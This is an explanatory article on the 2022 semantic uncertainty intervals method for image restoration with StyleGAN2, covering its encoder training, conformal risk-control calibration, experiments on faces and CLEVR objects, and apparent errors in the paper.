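# Semantic Uncertainty Intervals for Disentangled Latent Spaces: the 2022 method of Sankaranarayanan, Angelopoulos, Bates, Romano and Isola

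## Why uncertainty about a restored image is hard to state

Semantic uncertainty intervals are error bars for restored images, expressed in features that a person would recognise, such as the width of a smile or the presence of glasses. A program that sharpens a blurred photograph or fills in a missing patch has to estimate missing detail, and the intervals give a range for that estimate. Sankaranarayanan, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2022) proposed them in *Semantic uncertainty intervals for disentangled latent spaces*, with a statistical guarantee on how often they miss the true value. Research on language models uses "semantic uncertainty" for a different idea, how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when someone repeats the same question.

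A blurred face shows why such a range is needed. Shrinking a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel portrait by a factor of 32 leaves 32 by 32 pixels, each replacing 1,024 of the originals. Eyelashes and the thin rims of glasses disappear. Many different sharp faces shrink to the same small picture, and their number grows exponentially with the scale factor, as Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020) point out in *PULSE*.

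Menon and colleagues also explain why ordinary sharpening programs tend to return smooth, vague images. Training usually penalises the squared difference between each pixel of the program's output and the same pixel of the true image, and the output with the lowest expected penalty is a weighted average of all the sharp faces that fit the input. Averaging blurs the details that differ between those faces. Menon and colleagues' program, PULSE, instead searches the faces that a trained image generator can make until it finds one that matches the input when shrunk. That face looks real, but another search can return the face of a different person that matches the input equally well.

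Someone who sees only one of these faces can't know about the others. In June 2020, Face Depixelizer, an online tool built on PULSE, turned a pixelated but recognisable picture of Barack Obama into a sharp portrait of a white man, according to Vice's *This Image of a White Barack Obama Is AI's Racial Bias Problem*. The tool repeatedly did this to pictures of Black people, according to the OECD's *AI Image Reconstruction Tool Exposes Racial Bias by Turning Black Faces White* (2020). The argument that followed was mostly about racial bias, but the result also lacked error bars, and a single sharp portrait doesn't show that anything about the face is in doubt.

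Sharpening a picture of a face is an example of an inverse problem, in which a program receives a damaged image and has to work backwards to the true one. The task is called super-resolution if the image has lost resolution, and inpainting if part of it is masked. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues treat both. In either case the damage has destroyed information, so even a better program still has to guess. It should therefore give some kind of range as its answer, but it is hard to decide what that should be a range of.

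### A range for every pixel

The most obvious way to state uncertainty about a restored image is pixel by pixel. In February 2022, Angelopoulos, Kohli and colleagues showed how to put a guaranteed interval around every pixel in *Image-to-Image Regression with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification and Applications in Imaging*. Their network outputs a best guess for each pixel, with rough lower and upper limits. They then take images that were not used in training and whose true pixel values are known, and widen or narrow all the intervals by one common factor until enough of the true values fall inside.

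The user sets two tolerances, alpha and delta. With both at 0.1, there is at least a 90% chance that the choice of calibration images gives intervals that miss at most 10% of the true pixel values, on average over new images. This guarantee holds for any network, though a bad one will produce wide intervals.

Such a map of intervals can give a doctor reason to doubt part of an image. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues trained a network on 27,993 slices of knee MRI, undersampled by a factor of four to imitate a faster scan. One reconstruction contained a structure that did not exist in the full scan, and the intervals there were wide.

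A guarantee about a share of the pixels doesn't limit which pixels the intervals miss. The knee slices measure 320 by 320, or 102,400 pixels, so a tolerance of 10% allows about 10,000 misses per image. A lesion 40 pixels across covers at most 1,600 pixels, so the intervals could miss all of them in every patient and still meet the guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that intervals can meet the requirement while systematically missing the most difficult pixels, so they also reported the misses separately for narrow and wide intervals.

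Even if every pixel's interval contained the true value, separate intervals would still not show how pixels vary together. Suppose half of the sharp faces that fit a blurred input wear dark-rimmed glasses. Each pixel along the rim is then either dark or skin-coloured, so its interval has to cover both. The rim pixels are all dark or all light together, but their separate intervals do not show this. A possible shadow under the brow would give much the same band of wide intervals, and so would glasses that are certainly there but whose exact position is unclear. Drawing the extremes does not help either, because setting every pixel to its lower limit gives a darker picture that need not resemble any of the faces that fit.

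Nadis (2023), in *Putting clear bounds on uncertainty*, quotes Sankaranarayanan as saying that "meaningful objects occur within groups of pixels, not within an individual pixel". The motivating example in the 2022 paper is a fast MRI scan. The doctor wants to know whether there is a tumour and, if so, its size and shape, which can't be determined from any single pixel.

### Coordinates that stand for features

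Giving a range of smiles or hair colours requires a way to describe an image as a list of features. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues use a generative adversarial network, or GAN, for this. A GAN consists of two neural networks that train against each other (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, *GAN Inversion*, 2021). The generator turns a list of numbers into an image, and the discriminator tries to tell the generator's images from real ones. The list of numbers is called the latent code, and the space of all such lists is the latent space. Nearby codes produce similar images, and moving a code in the right direction can make a face older or give it a smile.

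This yields one error bar per feature only if each coordinate corresponds to one feature. A latent space is disentangled when changing one coordinate changes only one feature of the image. In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) measured how closely the latent spaces of StyleGAN2, the generator that the 2022 method uses, meet that ideal. StyleGAN2 turns a random starting code into an intermediate code of 512 numbers, and each layer of the network then converts that intermediate code into style parameters, which control the layer's individual channels. A generator of faces at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 9,088 of these parameters, and together they span what Wu and colleagues call StyleSpace, or style space.

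To compare the stages, Wu and colleagues generated 500,000 faces and ran 40 classifiers on each, for attributes such as smiling, lipstick and grey hair. They kept the 31 attributes that were neither too rare nor too common and trained models to predict them from the codes. They then scored each stage on three measures, each with a maximum of 1. Disentanglement is how far each coordinate captures at most one attribute, completeness is how far each attribute depends on at most one coordinate, and informativeness is how accurately the code predicts the attributes.

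| Latent space of StyleGAN2 | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting code (Z) | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Intermediate code (W) | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Style space (S) | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

Many editing methods use a variant called W+, in which each layer receives its own intermediate code. In a separate test on other images, style space again scored higher than W+ for disentanglement, 0.63 to 0.54, but the gap was smaller.

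Wu and colleagues then searched for single channels that control a named attribute. They found at least one for 16 of 26 attributes, including eyeglasses and smiling, but none for brown hair or youth. Youth correlates with wrinkles, glasses and grey hair, so changing it takes several channels. Style space is therefore the best of StyleGAN2's own spaces for controlling attributes separately, but it is imperfect. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues call each coordinate of the latent code a semantic factor and assume, for simplicity, that it controls one feature. In practice they keep only the coordinates that earlier analysis of style space had found to be disentangled.

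A generated face comes with its true latent code, the one the generator made it from, but a photograph of a real person has no such known code. GAN inversion is the search for a code whose generated image looks like a given photograph, and Xia and colleagues group the methods by how they search. Some adjust the code step by step until the generated image matches, which is accurate but slow. Others train a network, called an encoder, to output a code directly, which is fast but tends to lose detail, sometimes including the person's identity. Hybrid methods start from the encoder's code and refine it. A close match can also be misleading. Wu and colleagues got their most faithful copies by searching in style space itself, but the faces showed unnatural artefacts when they edited those codes.

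Restoration requires more than inversion because the encoder receives only the damaged image, and many codes may be consistent with it. Xia and colleagues leave PULSE out of their survey for this reason. The 2022 method's encoder must estimate a code from the damaged image and also produce lower and upper bounds for each semantic factor.

### What a calibrated interval promises

The bounds come from quantile regression, which trains a model to predict the value below which a chosen share of outcomes falls, rather than a typical value as in ordinary regression. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that this takes only a lopsided penalty. For the 95% quantile, a guess that is too low is penalized 19 times as much as one that is too high by the same amount, so the model learns to guess high.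 A second output, trained with the penalty reversed, predicts the 5% quantile, and about 90% of outcomes should fall between the two.

A network can learn its quantiles badly, so they need to be checked on a calibration set of examples with known answers that were not used in training. The best-known method is conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed from the late 1990s on. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) introduces it with a simple version for a model that predicts a single number. One measures the model's error on each calibration example and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. With 500 examples and a target of 90%, the 451st smallest error becomes the margin on both sides of every new prediction. The resulting interval contains the right answer with probability at least 90%, provided that the calibration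 examples and the new case come from the same source. This holds for any model and any distribution of the data, though a poor model may give a margin too wide to be useful.

That 90% probability is an average over both the new case and the random draw of the calibration set, as Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) explain in *Conformal Risk Control*. If many hospitals each calibrated the same model on 500 of their own scans, some would end up with intervals that cover 88% of their future patients and others with intervals that cover 92%. Conformal prediction guarantees only the average across hospitals, so 88% coverage at one hospital does not violate the guarantee.

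Risk-controlling prediction sets give that hospital a stronger guarantee. In *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) separate the two sources of chance. The user chooses a tolerable risk, alpha, and a tolerable probability, delta, that calibration fails to achieve it. With delta at 10%, at least nine in ten hospitals can expect a risk no higher than alpha on their own future patients. The idea goes back to the tolerance regions of 1940s statistics. Its drawback is that calibration must leave some margin for an unrepresentative calibration sample.

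Basic conformal prediction counts an error only when the set leaves out the answer. Bates and colleagues also allowed the risk to be the average of any loss that shrinks as the sets grow. In their example of diagnosis from MRI, leaving out a stroke has a loss of 100 and leaving out a normal result has a loss of 0.1. This flexibility lets the method handle an image with many features. For Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, the loss on one image is the share of its semantic factors that fall outside their intervals, and the risk is the expected value of that share. Their guarantee has the same form as the one for pixels, with semantic factors in place of pixel values.

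### The authors and their claim

The two guarantees are similar because Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and Yaniv Romano worked on both. Angelopoulos and Bates, then at the University of California, Berkeley, had developed risk-controlling prediction sets with three colleagues. Romano, at the Technion in Israel, had combined quantile regression with conformal prediction in 2019, working with Evan Patterson and Emmanuel Candès, and the pixel intervals build directly on that work.

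The other two authors were at MIT. Swami Sankaranarayanan, who led the study, was a postdoctoral researcher at its Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and Phillip Isola was an associate professor of electrical engineering and computer science. Isola, Ali Jahanian and Lucy Chai had studied how far one can steer a GAN's images by moving through its latent space. Isola had also helped develop LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity that the new encoder uses in training. The five presented their paper at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in New Orleans in December 2022.

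Sankaranarayanan and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first algorithm to produce uncertainty intervals with formal statistical guarantees on a learned semantic representation, meaning one whose features come from a trained network rather than a list that people drew up. Earlier methods gave guaranteed intervals for pixels. Earlier work on restoration with GANs used a latent space but, by their account, concentrated on the accuracy of the single best guess. They state that their guarantee covers the values of the latent coordinates but not how well the generator has disentangled them.

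## How the intervals are trained, calibrated and shown

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues make their own examples because only generated images come with known latent codes. They draw a random latent code, run it through StyleGAN2 to get a sharp image, and then damage the image. Each example pairs the damaged image with the code they drew. They made 100,000 examples for each generator and randomly assigned 80% to training, 10% to calibration and 10% to validation. The generator stays fixed throughout. One drawback is that the encoder learns only from generated faces.

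For super-resolution, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues shrink each image by a factor picked at random from 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32, then enlarge it to the encoder's input size, which is 256 by 256 pixels for faces. A factor of 1 leaves the image undamaged. For inpainting, they assign every pixel a random number between 0 and 1 and blank out those with numbers below a threshold. Thresholds of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 remove about 30%, 60% and 90% of the image. The encoder also receives the mask, so it can distinguish missing pixels from dark ones. Because the same encoder is trained on both clear and badly damaged faces, it can learn to give narrow bounds for clear inputs and wide bounds for damaged ones.

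### Training the encoder

The encoder starts with a ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, which condenses the damaged image into a small set of features. Three output branches, called heads, each use these features to produce 9,088 numbers, one for every coordinate of style space. One head gives the point estimate, the encoder's best guess at the code. The other two estimate a lower and an upper quantile, which are the 5% and 95% quantiles when alpha is 0.1.

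The point estimate has to satisfy three penalties at once:

total penalty = code error + 10 × identity penalty + 10 × perceptual penalty

The code error, or L1 loss, is the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and the true coordinates. It weights all coordinates equally, although an error of the same size may be invisible in one and obvious in another. The other two penalties therefore compare the face generated from the estimated code with the undamaged original. The perceptual penalty, LPIPS, compares the features that an image-classification network extracts from the two pictures. The identity penalty uses a network that turns each face into a list of numbers, such that the lists for different people are far apart.

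The identity penalty should be 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 0 when they point in the same direction. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues print the similarity itself, and minimising that would push the two identities apart. This is probably a misprint, since they describe the penalty as encouraging a match. Their public code can't confirm this, because they released the evaluation code but listed the training code as "coming soon". The code builds on an earlier StyleGAN encoder from *Encoding in Style* (Richardson, Alaluf and colleagues, 2020), which gives the formula with the right sign.

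Richardson and colleagues also tested what the identity penalty adds. They encoded undamaged photographs of celebrities and used a separate face-recognition network to compare each copy with its original. The average similarity was 0.56 with the penalty and 0.19 without it. The pixel error and the perceptual error were the same either way, to two decimal places, so an encoder can evidently preserve identity much less well without scoring worse on those measures.

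Sankaranarayanan and colleagues compared three settings for the weight on the image penalties. On badly damaged inputs, the average interval size fell from 5.23 with no penalties to 5.1 at a weight of 1 and 4.7 at a weight of 10. On easy inputs it hardly changed. They chose 10 mainly because the reconstructions looked better, and they add that a wider search might find a better setting.

The two quantile heads train on the lopsided penalty of quantile regression. For the 95% quantile, with a guess q and a true value z, it is:

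- 0.95 × (z − q) if the true value is above the guess
- 0.05 × (q − z) if the true value is at or below the guess

Suppose the guess is 0.6. A true value of 0.7 costs 0.095, and a true value of 0.5 costs only 0.005.

An example shows why the guess settles at the 95% quantile. If 100 training images look alike to the encoder but have different true values, raising the guess by 0.01 reduces the penalty by 0.0095 for each true value above the guess and increases it by 0.0005 for each one below. With 10 values above and 90 below, the total penalty falls by 0.095 and rises by 0.045, so training keeps raising the guess. With 5 above and 95 below, both changes are 0.0475, so raising the guess no longer reduces the total penalty. The lower head uses the same penalty with the two weights swapped.

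Sankaranarayanan and colleagues apply the quantile penalty only to coordinates they consider disentangled. They multiply the predictions and the true values by a mask of ones and zeros, so the other coordinates add nothing to the penalty. This leaves more of the encoder's capacity for the features that people will look at. The point estimate must still cover all 9,088 coordinates, because the generator needs a complete code to make an image.

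The mask relies on Wu and colleagues' analysis of style space. Of the 9,088 coordinates, 3,040 control how the generator converts its internal features into colours, and Wu and colleagues found that none of these has a local effect. They tested the remaining 6,048 on 1,000 generated faces and found that 1,871 of them each consistently changed one region of the face more than any other. About 35% of those controlled clothes and 21% hair.

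Sankaranarayanan and colleagues don't say how many coordinates their own mask keeps. The number affects how to read their results because the quantile heads aren't trained on the excluded coordinates, so the risk is meaningful only as a share of those that remain, each of which counts equally. If the mask kept all 1,871 coordinates, more than a third of the "semantic factors" would concern clothing.

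### From quantiles to intervals

Calibration corrects the trained quantiles by stretching or shrinking every interval around its point estimate. With f for the point estimate of one factor, and q_low and q_high for its two quantiles, the interval runs between these ends:

lower end = f − lambda × max(0, f − q_low)

upper end = f + lambda × max(0, q_high − f)

If a factor has a point estimate of 0.4 and quantiles of 0.1 and 0.6, the lower half of its interval is 0.3 wide and the upper half is 0.2 wide. A lambda of 1 leaves the interval as the encoder produced it, from 0.1 to 0.6. A lambda of 1.5 stretches the halves to 0.45 and 0.3, so the interval runs from −0.05 to 0.70 and now includes values such as 0.65 that were outside the original.

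Multiplying by lambda keeps the relative widths that the encoder has learned. An interval that was three times as wide as another stays three times as wide, whereas adding a fixed margin to both would reduce that ratio. But the same lambda applies to every factor, even if the encoder's intervals are too narrow for glasses and too wide for hair. The earlier intervals for pixels have the same weakness, and *QUTCC* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way round it. Its network can output any quantile, so calibration changes which quantiles are used, for instance 97% instead of 95%. The width then changes by a different factor at each pixel.

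The maximum in the two formulas sets a half-width to zero when a quantile falls on the wrong side of the point estimate. This can happen because the three heads produce their outputs separately, and nothing forces the upper quantile to lie above the point estimate. If the point estimate is 0.4 and the upper quantile is 0.35, the upper half-width is zero and stays zero when multiplied by any lambda. The interval then misses a true value of 0.45 however large lambda becomes. A large enough lambda is therefore guaranteed to bring the loss to zero only if no half-width is zero, although Sankaranarayanan and colleagues write that it always does.

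Software for the earlier pixel method guards against this in a limited way. lightning-uq-box's *Source code for lightning_uq_box.uq_methods.img2img_conformal*, an open-source adaptation of that code, keeps every half-width at or above one millionth. The interval can then be stretched in principle, but covering the value of 0.45 would take a lambda of 50,000, and the default maximum is 6. A few such crossings do little harm, because calibration counts them as misses and widens the other intervals to compensate, but if there are too many, no lambda is large enough.

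### Choosing lambda

The loss for one image, the share of factors missed, is:

loss = 1 − (number of factors inside their intervals) / D

Here D is the number of factors. With 200 factors and 14 misses, the loss is 0.07. The printed formula divides by HW, the number of pixels, which must be a slip left over from the pixel method. A 1,024-by-1,024 image has more than a million pixels and at most 9,088 factors, so the loss as printed could never fall below 0.99. The paper's introduction also mistakenly gives the fraction of true values inside the intervals as alpha. The formula that follows shows that it is 1 minus alpha.

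Risk is the expected value of this loss, so the guarantee of a risk-controlling prediction set is, in symbols:

P(risk > alpha) ≤ delta

where the probability is over the random draw of the calibration set. The difficulty is that nobody can compute the risk exactly. One can only measure the average loss on the calibration images, and that observed risk may be too low by luck.

The remedy in Bates and colleagues is to add a safety margin. Hoeffding's inequality, a result from 1963, limits how far an average can stray from its expected value. For n independent losses between 0 and 1, the probability that the observed risk falls short of the true risk by x or more is at most exp(−2nx²). Setting this equal to delta and solving for x gives the margin:

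margin = √( ln(1/delta) / (2n) )

The observed risk plus this margin is an upper bound that the true risk exceeds with probability at most delta. With alpha and delta at 0.1 and 5,000 calibration images, the margin is about 0.015, so the observed risk must be below about 0.085. With 100 images the margin is 0.107, which is more than alpha, so no lambda passes, even if its intervals miss nothing.

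Calibration then picks the smallest lambda for which the upper bound is below alpha at that value and every larger one. In practice, one starts with a large lambda and lowers it until the upper bound is no longer below alpha. Suppose alpha is 0.1 and, with 5,000 images, the observed risk is 0.070 at a lambda of 1.3, 0.077 at 1.2, 0.083 at 1.1 and 0.089 at 1.0. The upper bounds are 0.085, 0.092, 0.098 and 0.104. Only the last exceeds alpha, so calibration picks 1.1. In the 2022 paper, the condition reads "for all alpha′ ≥ alpha", which makes no sense because alpha is fixed. It should be "for all lambda′ ≥ lambda", as in Bates and colleagues' original.

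Hoeffding's simple margin is the same size whether the risk is near 0.1 or near 0.5. It is wider than necessary when the risk is low, because losses between 0 and 1 that average 0.1 can't vary as much as losses that average 0.5. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues therefore use the Hoeffding-Bentkus bound, also from Bates and colleagues. It takes the smaller of two error probabilities, one from a sharper version of Hoeffding's inequality and the other from an inequality by Vidmantas Bentkus, which compares the losses with a series of yes-or-no trials. The table shows how much room each bound leaves when alpha and delta are both 0.1.

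| Calibration images | Hoeffding margin | Highest observed risk that passes (Hoeffding) | Highest observed risk that passes (Hoeffding-Bentkus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.107 | none | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 0.034 | 0.066 | 0.082 |
| 5,000 | 0.015 | 0.085 | 0.092 |
| 10,000 | 0.011 | 0.089 | 0.095 |

A higher permitted risk means a smaller lambda and narrower intervals. The tighter bound helps most when there are few calibration images. With 100 images, calibration is possible using the tighter bound but not the simple margin.

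Bates and colleagues recommend a third bound, due to Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas, for losses that can take values between 0 and 1, such as the share of missed factors. This bound accounts for how much the loss varies from image to image. If the intervals miss about the same share of factors in every image, a modest sample gives an accurate average, but the Hoeffding-Bentkus bound doesn't get any tighter as a result. The 2022 intervals are therefore probably a little wider than they need to be.

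This hardly matters for generated images, because one can always make more of them. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues point out that this also makes it easy to require a very small delta. With 5,000 images, cutting delta from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the simple margin only from 0.015 to 0.026. A hospital with 100 labelled scans can't generate more, so the same cut would widen its margin much further.

An implementation also has to check whether calibration has failed. The lightning-uq-box code starts at a lambda of 6 and tries smaller values. If the bound fails at the first value it tries, the code returns 6 without a warning, and the user gets intervals that lack the guarantee.

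### Why the guarantee holds

Calibration tries many values of lambda on the same images and keeps the smallest that passes. Bates and colleagues prove that this repeated testing doesn't undermine the guarantee, even though the upper bound could be wrong at any of the values. The proof relies on the risk never rising as lambda grows, because a larger lambda widens the intervals and wider intervals can't miss more factors.

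Let lambda* be the smallest value at which the true risk is at most alpha. If the risk changes smoothly with lambda, it equals alpha at lambda*. Suppose calibration picks a lambda whose true risk is above alpha. That lambda must be smaller than lambda*. But calibration accepts a value only if the upper bound is also below alpha at every larger value, so the bound must have been below alpha at lambda*. Since the true risk at lambda* is alpha, the bound was below the true risk there, which happens with probability at most delta.

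The bound therefore has to hold at only one point, which doesn't depend on the calibration images drawn. The argument also requires the calibration images and the new image to be independent draws from the same source. Bates and colleagues assume for convenience that some lambda brings the risk to zero. Crossed quantiles can prevent this, but the general version of their theorem requires only a lambda that brings the risk down to alpha.

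The argument doesn't hold for a measure of error that can rise as lambda grows. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) handles that case by treating each lambda as a separate hypothesis to test. The simplest version divides delta among all the candidates, so with 1,000 values and a delta of 0.1, each test may fail with a probability of only 0.0001. The semantic intervals avoid that division because they are nested, with each interval containing all the narrower ones.

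### Drawing the result

A calibrated interval from −0.05 to 0.70 is hard for most people to interpret, so the last step turns it into images. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues take the point estimate of the whole code, replace one coordinate with the lower end of its interval, and run the result through the generator to get an image. They do the same with the upper end, and the two images show how far that one feature could vary.

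The project page, *semantic uncertainty intervals*, shows this for a blurred picture of a simple solid object. In the pair for shape, one image shows a cylinder and the other a sphere, so the blurred input could show either. The pair for colour shows two similar colours, because blurring leaves colour largely intact. "Lower" and "upper" refer only to the numbers. In one of the paper's face examples, the person wears glasses in the lower image but not in the upper one.

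Changing one latent coordinate at a time separates the sources of uncertainty only to the extent that the coordinates are disentangled. If the coordinate for glasses also ages the face, the images at the two ends of its interval will show both changes, and a viewer can't tell which one the interval describes.

Errors in the point estimate also appear in the pictures, because each picture changes one coordinate and keeps the others at their estimated values. Suppose the true face has glasses and grey hair, but the point estimate has brown hair and no glasses. The pair of images for glasses may include a face with glasses and brown hair, and the pair for hair colour may include a face with grey hair and no glasses. Both intervals can contain the true value even though no image shows a face with both glasses and grey hair.

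## What the experiments measured

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested the method on faces and on simple computer-drawn objects. For the faces, they used a published StyleGAN2 model trained on Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), a collection of 70,000 photographs at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. For the objects, they trained their own small StyleGAN2 on pictures based on CLEVR, a dataset of simple solid shapes. Only colour and shape vary in these pictures, while lighting, material and camera stay fixed.

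The CLEVR generator makes images of 128 by 128 pixels and has 204 style coordinates, compared with 9,088 for the face generator. Only two features vary in the CLEVR images, so most of the coordinates can't control a feature of their own. Wu and colleagues had searched for well-separated coordinates in generators of faces, bedrooms and cars, but Sankaranarayanan's team doesn't explain how it chose coordinates for CLEVR.

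Both tolerances, alpha and delta, were 0.1 unless the team states otherwise.

### Pictures of the intervals

The first results are pictures. For the blurred face that may or may not have glasses, another pair of images shows greyer or browner hair. Both uncertainties are reasonable because neither feature is clear in the blurred input. For the blurred CLEVR object that could be a cylinder or a sphere, the interval for colour contained the true value only after calibration.

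A second set of pictures shows one face with different parts covered. The lower and upper images are nearly the same when nothing is covered. Covering the eyes makes them differ in glasses, and covering the mouth makes them differ in whether the woman's smile shows her teeth. When almost everything is covered, they show different people. Reducing the resolution 16-fold has a similar effect, and the two images then differ in hair shape, glasses, facial hair and apparent gender.

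These examples are the best evidence that the intervals respond to which information is missing, but the team selected them and there are only a handful. The masks that cover just the eyes or the mouth are also hard to reconcile with the training masks, which blank out random pixels across the picture. The team doesn't explain how it made the eye and mouth masks.

The lower and upper images show different people. Changing one disentangled coordinate shouldn't turn one person into another, so the lower image probably has every factor at its lower end and the upper image every factor at its upper end. If so, each image combines extremes that may never occur together. The lower end could mean glasses for one coordinate and darker hair for another.

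Sankaranarayanan and colleagues took 500 generated faces at each of three levels of difficulty and compared the images at the two ends of the intervals. Across the three levels, the identity distance, computed with a face-recognition network, rose from 0.03 to 0.06 to 0.08. The perceptual distance, LPIPS, rose from 0.17 to 0.21 to 0.24.

The printed formula gives a similarity, but the reported identity figures must be 1 minus that similarity. The figure for the easiest inputs is 0.03, which as a similarity would mean almost unrelated faces, yet these are the inputs where the two ends of the interval look most alike.

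An identity distance of 0.08 is small, equivalent to a similarity of 0.92. When Richardson and colleagues compared celebrity photographs with copies made by GAN inversion, the most accurate method they tested reached a similarity of 0.77. The comparison is rough because they may have used a different recognition network. Still, it suggests that even on hard inputs such a network would usually match the two ends as the same person, and that the almost fully masked face is an extreme case. The team doesn't specify whether it moved one factor or all of them for this test. If each pair differed in only one factor, that would also make the distances small.

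### Interval size and damage

Useful intervals should widen as the input gets worse. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues checked this by shrinking images by factors of 1, 8 and 32, which they call easy, medium and hard. It isn't clear whether the shrinking starts from images 1,024 pixels wide or from the 256-pixel-wide images that the encoder receives, so a hard input has either 32 by 32 or 8 by 8 pixels of information. The table gives the average interval sizes they report and the risk.

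| Measure | Generated images | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Average interval size, easy inputs | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Average interval size, hard inputs | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Risk before calibration | 0.114 | 0.267 |
| Risk after calibration | 0.085 | 0.096 |

Damage adds 2.2 to the average size in both columns. Photographs add 0.6 at both levels, which the team expected because the encoder had never trained on photographs.

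The intervals on easy inputs are already more than half as wide as those on hard ones. Yet an undamaged generated face should leave little doubt about its code. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019), which introduced StyleGAN2, reports a search for codes that reproduce given images, and the search succeeded almost perfectly for generated images. The width of 2.5 on easy inputs therefore probably reflects the encoder's limits more than missing information. Some of it may come from fine detail, because the encoder receives even an undamaged face at only 256 by 256 pixels.

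The sizes have no stated unit, so they are best read as relative. Some coordinates may also have much larger ranges than others, and without scaling, a few of them could dominate the average. Wu and colleagues divided each coordinate's deviation by its typical spread before comparing coordinates, but Sankaranarayanan's team doesn't mention doing this.

The averages also don't show that the encoder identifies which features are uncertain. An encoder could produce the same increase by estimating how blurred the picture is and widening every interval equally. The masked faces suggest that this encoder does more than that, but the team didn't measure whether covering the eyes widens the interval for glasses more than the one for a smile.

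Histograms show the full spread of interval sizes for faces and for CLEVR objects. In both, the intervals grow with the damage to the images. The face histogram is labeled FFHQ, but the text describes 2,000 photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of 30,000 celebrity portraits. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues describe the images as generated in an earlier version of the paper, so the error may be in the newer text, not the label. The CLEVR axis starts at −0.5, although a width can't be negative. Smoothing, plotting margins or crossing quantiles could explain this.

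### Risk before and after calibration

On generated images, the encoder's intervals missed 11.4% of the factors before calibration, close to the 10% that the 5% and 95% quantiles should leave out. Calibration reduced the misses to 8.5%, or from about 23 to 17 for a face with 200 factors.

The observed risk of 8.5% is a little lower than necessary. If there were 5,000 calibration images, the Hoeffding-Bentkus bound that the team says it used would allow about 9.2%. The simple Hoeffding margin would allow 8.5%, the same as the reported figure. This may be a coincidence, as the team doesn't say how many calibration images it used for this result.

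A single calibration could succeed by luck, so Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also repeated the calibration 100 times. Each time, they randomly split the calibration set in half, chose lambda on one half and measured the risk on the other. They did this for super-resolution and inpainting of faces and for super-resolution of CLEVR objects. Before calibration, the risk was lower for super-resolution of faces than for the other two tasks. Calibration lowered the risk in all three, and the team reports that the results satisfy the guarantee.

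With delta at 0.1, the guarantee would allow the true risk to exceed 0.1 in about ten of 100 independent calibrations. The team shows the results as histograms and doesn't count the runs that exceeded 0.1. The runs aren't independent, because they all reuse the same images and trained encoder. They test the choice of lambda well enough, but not how much the results would change with a newly trained encoder.

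### The test on photographs

The experiments described so far used images whose true latent codes the team knew. For CelebA-HQ, the team had to estimate the codes by GAN inversion of the undamaged photographs. It then calibrated on a mixture of these photographs and generated images, without retraining the encoder.

Before calibration, the intervals missed 26.7% of the factors on photographs, compared with about 11% on generated faces, so testing the encoder only on generated faces would have understated the error on photographs. After calibration, the intervals missed 9.6% of the factors on photographs. This is the paper's strongest evidence that calibration matters, because the uncalibrated intervals were badly wrong.

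The 9.6% measures agreement with the inverted codes, which are estimates. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues say that the inverted images look convincingly like the photographs. But the StyleGAN2 developers found clear differences between photographs and their inverted images, even for photographs from the generator's training set. In the comparison by Richardson and colleagues, searching for a code took about three minutes per photograph and reached a similarity of only 0.77.

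Sankaranarayanan's team also doesn't say which latent space it searched. The choice may matter, because the codes that Wu and colleagues found in style space gave close copies but unnatural edits. If the inverted codes were unlike those of ordinary generated faces, some of the 26.7% would be due to the inversion and not to how the encoder handles photographs.

It also seems unlikely that one lambda produced both columns of the table. If the encoder's errors followed a bell curve, cutting the risk on photographs from 0.267 to 0.096 would take intervals about 1.5 times as wide. Widening them that much would cut the risk on generated images from 0.114 to about 0.02, well below the reported 0.085. This doesn't prove that there were two lambdas, because real errors may not follow a bell curve and crossed quantiles can cause misses at any lambda. But the team may have calibrated separately for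 the generated images, and it doesn't report how many photographs the mixture contained.

In one example, the input photograph's resolution was reduced by a factor of 32, and the encoder's best guess showed a different person. Calibration stretched the intervals for smile, glasses and hair by the same proportion. The images at the ends of the intervals changed visibly for smile and glasses but hardly changed for hair.

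### What the team did not measure

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues report only risks averaged over factors, with no coverage for any single factor. If 200 factors count toward the average and three of them concern glasses, intervals that missed all three in every image would add only 0.015 to the risk. The real number of factors and the size of the mask are unknown. They also don't break the risk down by level of damage, so the intervals could miss far more factors on hard inputs than on easy ones.

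The team also didn't compare the method with any other. A low risk alone would not show that this method is better, because calibration can bring much cruder intervals, such as ones with the same width for every image, to about the same risk. The learned intervals are worth the extra training only if they are narrower than the crude ones at equal risk, and the team didn't test this.

The figures have no error bars. In the paper's checklist, the team writes that it expects some randomness but that the encoder behaves consistently across runs. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues reported perceptual distances of 0.16, 0.23 and 0.28 in the earlier version of the paper and 0.17, 0.21 and 0.24 in the final version, which gives some idea of how much the numbers can vary. The increase from easy to hard shrank from 0.12 to 0.07, and the team doesn't explain the change.

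When the team varied the weight on the image penalties, the average interval size on easy inputs was 2.56 at a weight of 0, 2.4 at 1 and 2.5 at 10. Without repeated training runs, nobody can tell whether the dip at 1 is real. The drop on hard inputs was larger, about 10%.

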